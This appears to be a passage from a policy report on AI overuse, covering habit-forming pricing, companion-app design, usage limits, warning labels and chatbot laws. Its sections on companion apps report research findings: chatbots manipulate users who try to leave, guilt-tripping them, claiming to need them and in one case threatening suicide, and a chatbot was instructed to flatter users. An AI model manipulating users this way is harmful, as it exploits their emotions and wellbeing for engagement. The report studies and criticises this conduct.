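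In the model, the government should switch from subsidizing AI to taxing it once AI has lowered pay for cognitive work so far that cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. Growiec and colleagues think this point could come soon. Their model covers investment in AI systems but not habits or skill loss, so it does not rule out a need to correct how people use AI. But until pay falls that far, a tax on computing to curb overuse would discourage investment that, under the model, the government should subsidize.

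### Why a seller may start cheap

When a good forms a habit, each hour sold today raises demand tomorrow, so a seller may gain by charging less at first. Suppose an hour of AI costs a company $2 to supply, and its customer ignores the future. In the first year she buys 10 − *p* hours a week at a price of *p* dollars. In the second year she buys

10 + k × (first-year weekly hours) − p

where k is the strength of the habit. The company chooses both prices to make the most profit over the two years.

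| Strength of habit, k | First-year price | Second-year price | Hours a week in each year | First-year profit, per week | Second-year profit, per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.00 | $6.00 | 4 | $16 | $16 |
| 0.5 | $4.67 | $7.33 | 5.3 | $14 | $28 |
| 1 | $2.00 | $10.00 | 8 | $0 | $64 |
| 1.2 | $0 | $12.00 | 10 | −$20 | $100 |

If users form no habit, the company charges $6 in both years. With the strongest habit in the table, it gives AI away in the first year, losing $20 a week, then earns $100 a week in the second. If it had charged $6 from the start, its weekly profits for the two years would have added up to $57 instead of $80.

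A customer who looks ahead is harder to exploit. She expects the price to rise, so she limits her use in the free year or asks for a guaranteed price.

Competition matters more, because the company can recover its early losses only if the habit ties customers to its own product. A programmer who can no longer write code by hand needs an assistant, but any good one will do, and competition between companies will keep the price down. Someone attached to a particular companion cannot take its personality and memories to another app. Companies that sell companions therefore have more to gain from this strategy than companies that sell coding assistants, unless the assistants also become hard to leave. Cheap AI may still have lasting effects on a whole profession, as in Lambiotte's model of lock-in, without any one company profiting from them.

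A low opening price is weak evidence that a company is trying to build a habit. The company may instead want people to find out whether the product suits them, or it may expect its costs to fall.

Low prices add to any overuse, whatever the company's motive for setting them. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that when a harmful good sells below cost, self-control problems can lead to "vast over-consumption". They also point out that a monopolist's high price can improve on competition because it discourages overuse much as a tax would, though the company's owners keep the money rather than the government.

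### Free plans, flat fees and advertising

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models how an AI company makes money from users who do not pay. The company decides whether to put an ad in each reply. An ad earns money immediately. A reply without one earns nothing at the time but adds to the user's stock of good experience, which makes her more likely to stay and, above some threshold, to subscribe.

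The company should show an ad only when the ad earns more than the future value of leaving it out. In simulations, heavy advertising raised revenue at first, but the company lost users and subscribers, and removing the ads later did not reverse those losses. Competition leads the company to show fewer ads, since annoyed users can go elsewhere.

This is a form of introductory pricing, with ad-free replies in place of a low price. The stock in the model could be fluency, attachment or lost skill, and the company would profit equally from each. In the basic version subscribers never cancel, so it probably overstates the value of the free period.

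Free plans for students apply the same strategy to people who could subscribe for decades. A student may later pay for AI because she has learned to use it well and it makes her more productive, or because she never learned to write without it. The company earns its fee either way, so its offer of a free plan is little evidence of which is more common. To find out, researchers could give a free plan to a randomly chosen half of applicants, then compare the two groups' unaided skills and later spending on AI.

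A flat fee can make overuse worse by driving away careful users but not those who overuse AI. Suppose the three users face a fee of $10 a week for unlimited AI. The careful user would gain only $8 from using it, so she declines. The unaware user thinks she will gain $50 and pays, although AI leaves her $10 worse off even before the fee. The present-biased user, deciding on the spot, expects a gain of $24.50 and pays too. If she had to sign up a week ahead, she would weigh the costs properly and decline. In practice, a company's subscribers will be a mixture of people who get the most from AI and people who are making a mistake.

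Flat fees and advertising give companies different reasons to build habits. Under a flat fee, each extra hour of use adds to the company's computing bill but brings in no extra revenue, so the company profits most from customers who rarely use the service but would be very reluctant to cancel. An app with ads can earn more from each extra message, at least until the ads drive people away, so it has a stronger reason to prolong conversations.

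### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps already use design to keep customers. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (*Playing Games with My Heart*, 2026) examined five popular apps and found that all five had manipulative features aimed at raising spending and use. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad whenever the user opened a chat, and suggested similar characters whenever the user closed one. Linky had daily tasks and slot-machine games.

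The conversations can have the same purpose. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships online, so these cases may be unusually dramatic.

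In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured how often companion apps reply manipulatively when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, for example by trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is built for well-being and run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

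Advertising does not explain these differences. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of the five apps and Chai had the lowest. De Freitas and colleagues do not determine whether companies wrote this behavior into their apps or it emerged from training.

In an experiment testing whether the tactics work, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each person received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a goodbye exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

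| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterward | Seconds spent afterward | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

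All five tactics kept people talking longer, but many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. In a sample of conversations that continued, 75% of people said again that they were going, and 43% seemed to be replying out of politeness. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment explained none of the increase. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's theory, in which a cue can make people use something without benefiting from it.

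The experiment does not show that the tactics build a habit. Even the most effective one added less than a minute and a half, and the experiment did not measure whether people came back the next day.

Some tactics harm companies more than others. People who read the clingy or coercive replies were much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. Hinting that they would miss something kept people longest and did no measurable harm to the app's reputation. A company that cared only about profit would therefore drop the clingy and coercive replies and keep the hints, unless rules on product design prevented it.

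The evidence for these costs is what people said they intended to do after reading a single exchange. Someone who hears "one more thing" every night might grow tired of it and cancel. Companies could test this by turning the tactic off for a random half of their users and comparing cancellations over several months.

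## Defaults, usage limits and disclosure

A tax raises the price of AI for everyone who pays it. Limits, default settings and warnings can help people who make a mistake while mostly leaving others alone, but only if they correct the mistake a person is making.

### Matching the tool to the mistake

The users in the earlier example each lose $6 worth of skill for every hour they spend with AI. Two are present-biased, one aware of her bias and the other naive, and both spend 7 hours a week when they would be better off with 4. A third does not know that she is losing skill and spends 10 hours, though 4 would be better for her too. The enthusiast also spends 7 hours, which is the right amount for that user.

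The table shows the lasting effect of four policies on each user's net gain, in dollars a week. Users can turn the default limit off, but the change takes effect only the following week.

| Policy | Present-biased, knows it | Present-biased, naive | Unaware of lost skill | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional limit | +$4.50 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Default limit of 4 hours | +$4.50 | +$4.50 | $0 | $0 |
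| Compulsory limit of 4 hours | +$4.50 | +$4.50 | +$18.00 | −$4.50 |
| Information about lost skill | $0 | $0 | +$18.00 | $0 |

The user who knows about her bias sets a limit as soon as the software offers one. The naive user already expects to stop at 4 hours, so she doesn't set a limit herself but leaves a default one on. The unaware user thinks 10 hours is right, so she turns the default limit off. She needs information that the present-biased users already have.

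These results depend on the week's delay. After 4 hours, both users feel that they would gain $4.50 by going on to 7, but only the enthusiast really would. If they could lift the limit at once by filling in a form, any form tedious enough to stop the present-biased user would also stop the enthusiast. A delay separates them because only the enthusiast wants the extra hours next week. She loses $4.50 once, in the week before her change takes effect.

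The example also assumes that whoever sets the default knows that 4 hours is right for most people. Nobody knows the right figure for AI, and if the default were too low, people too busy to change it would lose useful hours.

### Setting limits and keeping them

Few people look for limits on their own. At the start of the social media experiment, nearly a quarter of participants said they were interested in limits, but most of those who got the tool set one with guidance from the surveys. Allcott and colleagues contrast this with the tools built into most phones and platforms, which people rarely use, partly because companies hide them in settings menus. They suggest that governments could require companies to prompt users to set limits, or to turn on default limits that users can change.

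People also let their limits lapse. Detox is an iPhone app that interrupts users after they have scrolled continuously for a period they choose. In *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts*, Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues found that 252 of the app's 472 daily users had turned the interruptions off or set the period so long that they never happened. These users had chosen to install a self-control app, so ordinary chatbot users would probably be even less likely to keep their limits.

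The researchers then prompted 138 of the 252, chosen at random, to try a one-minute break after every ten minutes of use, and 46% accepted. In the following week, the app's measure of contact with the interruptions rose by 36 percentage points among those who accepted, relative to users who got no prompt. It did not change detectably among those who declined, so the average effect across everyone prompted was about 17 points. This suggests that a reminder can get people to use a limit they had neglected, but it does not establish that they spent less time on their phones, which is the more important outcome.

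Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2023), in *From Distraction to Dedication*, studied Pocket Points, an app that rewards students with discounts for keeping their phones locked in class. They randomly chose about half of 1,000 undergraduates at Texas A&M University and asked them to download it, which raised use of the app by 19 percentage points. These students felt less distracted in class, and their grades were 0.05 to 0.07 points higher on a four-point scale, though this estimate is imprecise. They also spent less time studying on campus, so some of their effort may have moved into the classroom.

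Among students asked to download the app, the more patient ones were more likely to use it. If the same holds for AI, optional limits will mostly attract people who need them less. But some students may have joined for the discounts rather than for help with self-control.

A limit also has to be firm enough to work and flexible enough that people keep it. A programmer who cannot lift her limit on the day her company's website crashes will probably delete the limit. Allcott and colleagues argue that a short delay before a limit lifts may solve this problem. If temptation fades within minutes, the delay will stop someone acting on impulse and only slightly inconvenience someone with a real need. People can override the limits on Apple's and Google's phones immediately, and nobody yet knows what length of delay would work best.

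For AI, the answer probably depends on the use. A ten-minute wait might be enough for someone who opens a companion app out of habit at midnight, but it would do little for a student whose essay is due in the morning, because he will have a reason to want help until he hands it in.

### Rules about when AI can help

Some rules restrict what AI does for people rather than how long they use it. In the 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested one such rule on 216 chess club members, who trained at home against a computer for 12 weeks. All the players got an alert whenever a position offered an important opportunity, and if they missed the best move, the software showed it to them afterward. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move on demand.

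INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players with the button improved by 30% and players without it by 64%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that a gap remained in tests weeks after the training ended. The group with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If progress were proportional to games played, this would explain a little under half of the gap in improvement, and the rest would come from learning less in each game. The harm came from asking for help in positions that were hard but within the player's ability. Asking for help in trivial or hopeless positions made little difference.

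This trial provides some of the best evidence so far of a self-control problem in AI use. Players understood that the button was bad for their chess, so a warning would have told them nothing new. One said in an interview that it "won't win me games against humans later on". But their use rose from about 5 times a game in the first week to 11 in the twelfth. Both strong and weak players overused the button, although those who had spent more time on chess before the trial lost less.

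The rise from 5 requests to 11 looks like a habit, but a stronger computer opponent could also explain it. The platform matched the computer's strength to each player's level. If it counted games won with the button toward that level, heavy users would have faced a stronger computer over time and needed more help to beat it.

Some players may have wanted to restrict themselves. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that 40% of players with the button picked "no tips" when asked what kind of training they would choose in future, making it the most popular answer. Glessmer takes this as a wish to avoid temptation. That is plausible, but the question was hypothetical, and choosing "no tips" also meant giving up the alerts, which some players may have found annoying. A better test would offer players a version with the alerts but no button and see whether they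 would pay for it.

Even with the button, using the AI was no worse than not using it. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than players who had not taken part in the study, although those who joined may already have been keener.

Restricting access can also take away useful help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics text before an unaided test. Some read alone, some could consult an AI tutor throughout, and some had to read for ten minutes before the tutor became available. Unrestricted access raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations over reading alone. Delayed access, which the researchers had expected to work best, raised them by a statistically insignificant 0.13. The difference between the two AI groups fell just short of statistical significance.

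Students who had to wait for the tutor sent a burst of long questions as soon as it became available, while the others used it gradually as they read. But the students who waited also had only 15 minutes with the tutor instead of 25. The lower scores could come from the wait or from the shorter time, because the trial did not test the two separately.

The chess and economics trials may have had different results because of what the AI could take over. The button did exactly what the chess players were trying to practice, and they had a reason to press it in every game. The economics students had no exercise to hand over, so the tutor could only help them understand the text. Withholding answers makes sense when AI can complete the exercise, but there is less reason to withhold explanations. Even in Berlin, the tutor mainly helped students who said they procrastinated less, so students with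 poor self-control may need more structure even when a tutor only explains.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports a trial in which delaying access to AI help did little harm to students learning to write proofs. The trial gave 75 students earlier access and 78 students later access. Earlier access raised homework scores by 2.56 points, but the two groups did about equally well on a midterm exam without AI.

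Other trials let everyone use AI but changed how they used it. In *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), some students followed a fixed five-step sequence to clarify and organize what they were learning, while others used the same AI freely. Contractor and Reyes calculate that the fixed steps raised later scores by 0.86 standard deviations compared with studying slides, while free use raised them by 0.09. Requiring students to take notes while using AI raised scores by 0.13 to 0.14.

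Written advice on how to use AI has had mixed results. It raised scores by 0.22 standard deviations in one of the trials that Contractor and Reyes describe. In another, at the University of Nottingham, students given advice pasted fewer questions into ChatGPT but did no better in the exam. Across the six trials they compare, advice worked in one of two, and changing the tool or the task worked in three of four. Six trials are too few to show which approach is better.

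A tool can also steer students toward specific questions while they solve problems. Users of one such tool, tested in *HelpCoach* (2026), retained more knowledge than users of an ordinary assistant, with an average change in score of 1.9 compared with 0.3. They did not rate their own self-regulation any higher, so the benefit may depend on having the tool.

AI companies now offer something similar. According to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025), ChatGPT's Study Mode gives hints and asks questions before showing a full answer, and Gemini's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks that the student has understood. If students can switch to the ordinary chatbot at any moment, these limits are optional and mainly suit students who want to learn and know they may be tempted.

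### Warning labels and reminders

Disclosure works by telling people something they do not know. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report did this for smokers, and according to an estimate that Becker and Murphy cite, people then smoked much less than they would have without it. Most users already know that a chatbot is a machine, so a label saying so gives them no new information.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested three labels on 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. One group saw a banner above the chat that identified the chatbot as AI. For a second group, the banner added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and for a third, it also mentioned harm to relationships and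 well-being. A fourth group saw no banner.

| Outcome, compared with no label | "AI, not human" | Warns that it may flatter | Also warns of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No detectable change | Lower | Lower |
| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable change | Lower | Lower |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
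| Belief that one was in the right | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Willingness to make amends | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The outcome most relevant to dependence is whether people would use the chatbot again. The two explicit warnings lowered this by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. That is a small effect on a stated intention after a single conversation, and people may learn to ignore a banner they see every day. People felt just as understood with the warnings as without them, so the warnings may also do little to reduce emotional attachment.

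Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection, because people trusted the chatbot less but still adopted its view of the conflict. This is a fair reading, but the margins of error are wide enough that the explicit warnings could have lowered people's belief that they were in the right by about 0.2 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest.

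More specific warnings have also raised awareness more than they have changed behavior. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each chatbot reply for problems such as flattery or false claims to human feelings, then highlights the passages it flags. Nearly all of the 45 people who used it for two weeks said they had become more aware of possible harms. The researchers found no clear change in behavior, although a study this small could miss a modest one.

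Disclosing that a chatbot is AI matters when users think they are talking with a person. In two trials with 492 participants, reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), AI created more closeness than human partners did in personal conversations, but only when the researchers had labeled it as human. Disclosure can therefore prevent attachment that rests on deception, but people who download a companion app already know they are talking to an AI.

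For her, reminders might even backfire. The media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo says in University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that some people confide in a chatbot because they know it is a machine. They do not expect it to judge them or spread gossip, and confiding in it can deepen attachment. MSUToday (2026) adds that constant reminders may sadden people who get comfort from a chatbot and wish it were human. These arguments come from related research. A company could test them by showing the reminders to a random half of its users and comparing how the two halves felt and how much they used the app over several months.

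### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have relied heavily on reminders of this kind. The two best-known American laws on companion chatbots impose these duties:

| Law | What the operator must do | Whom it protects | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | State that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could think it was | All users | January 1, 2026 |
| California, SB 243 | By default, remind users at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Users the operator knows are minors | January 1, 2026 |
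| New York, AI companion law | State that the user is not talking with a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation | All users | November 5, 2025 |

Both laws also require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, though this requirement is more about safety in a crisis than about habit.

The three-hour interval will miss many people with a problem. Someone who talks with a companion for two hours every night may never see a second notice, even if she has tried repeatedly to cut down. If she does talk for three hours, most of her evening is gone before the notice appears. It would be more helpful to remind her when she has used up the time she planned to spend, because the limit would be her own.

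California's reminder for minors includes a suggestion to take a break, so it might interrupt a session that has continued out of inertia. OpenAI has added similar prompts to long ChatGPT sessions. No published trial seems to have measured whether such prompts shorten chatbot sessions or whether people just dismiss them.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft set the interval for reminders at two hours and barred emotional companion services from obstructing users who want to leave. Such obstruction demonstrably prolongs conversations, and banning it barely affects people who are enjoying themselves, since they can carry on. New York's bill S9051B would also regulate design, by prohibiting AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

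In the European Union, the debate about addictive design has centered on social media. Allcott and colleagues cite the European Commission's preliminary 2026 finding that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to address addictive design more broadly.

### K.G.M. v. Meta

Courts can also penalize addictive design after the fact. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for negligent platform design and awarded $6 million in damages. The case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, was the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial, according to Allcott and colleagues. The award is trivial for companies of this size, but a thousand such awards would total $6 billion. A company that expected to pay for the harm its design caused would have a reason to avoid it, much as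 it would under a well-targeted tax.

One jury's verdict does not bind other courts, but this one matters for chatbots because the jury faulted the companies for how they had designed their products. A user could make the same claim against a companion app whose replies make her feel guilty for leaving. Her case might be simpler in one respect, because the company's own model writes those replies, while a social media company can argue that other people wrote the posts.

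A case about lost skill would be much harder to win. A programmer would have to show that an assistant had weakened her abilities, that this had harmed her, and that the assistant's design was at fault rather than her decision to use it. She would also be blaming the feature she had paid for, which is the assistant's ability to write code well.

Courts will need a way to distinguish addictive features from those people simply enjoy. Allcott and colleagues propose that a feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. By this test, a companion's memory of past conversations would probably not count as addictive, since many users would want it switched on next week. A feature that delays a user's goodbye might well count, and so might the chess button for the players who wanted no tips. Companies could collect the evidence cheaply by asking users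 each week which features they want for the week ahead. The test is less reliable for people with projection bias, who may ask for a feature because they do not foresee how attached they will become.

### Work, study and companionship

At work, limits on hours are the least suitable of these tools. They reduce an enthusiast's output, and an employer can ignore an employee's preferences about them. Regular unaided practice would protect skill more directly, and an employer could schedule it during slack periods. AI could also point out a problem and leave the worker to solve it. INSEAD Knowledge recommends alerts of this kind, which worked well for the chess players. A coding assistant, for example, could mark a suspicious line for a junior programmer without rewriting it. Nobody has yet tested whether such alerts preserve skill at work, and they would slow down an experienced programmer who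 has nothing left to learn from the bug.

Schools have a stronger case for restricting access, since their exercises are meant to build skill, and teachers already decide when students can use notes or calculators. The main difficulty is enforcement. An AI tutor that only gives hints helps little if students can open another chatbot, so having students work unaided in class may be more practical than a rule about AI use on homework.

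Students and parents may also need to act together, since parents will pay more for AI when more families use it. Allcott and colleagues describe Wait Until 8th, a pledge by American parents not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. It takes effect only when at least ten families in the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. More than 145,000 families have joined. A similar pledge for AI could cover a specific use, such as writing essays, and still let children use AI for explanations.

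For companionship, limits on time make more sense, because long conversations do harm partly by displacing other activities. A default limit late at night, which users could lift after a short wait, would reach naive users and delay others by a few minutes. A compulsory limit is riskier because it would cut off people who have few other sources of comfort, possibly when they most need it.

Adults can say how much they want to use a companion. Allcott and colleagues point out that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, and so may show little demand for limits. The same is probably true of companions. Parental controls and stricter defaults are therefore better justified for minors, though they depend on the company knowing a user's age.
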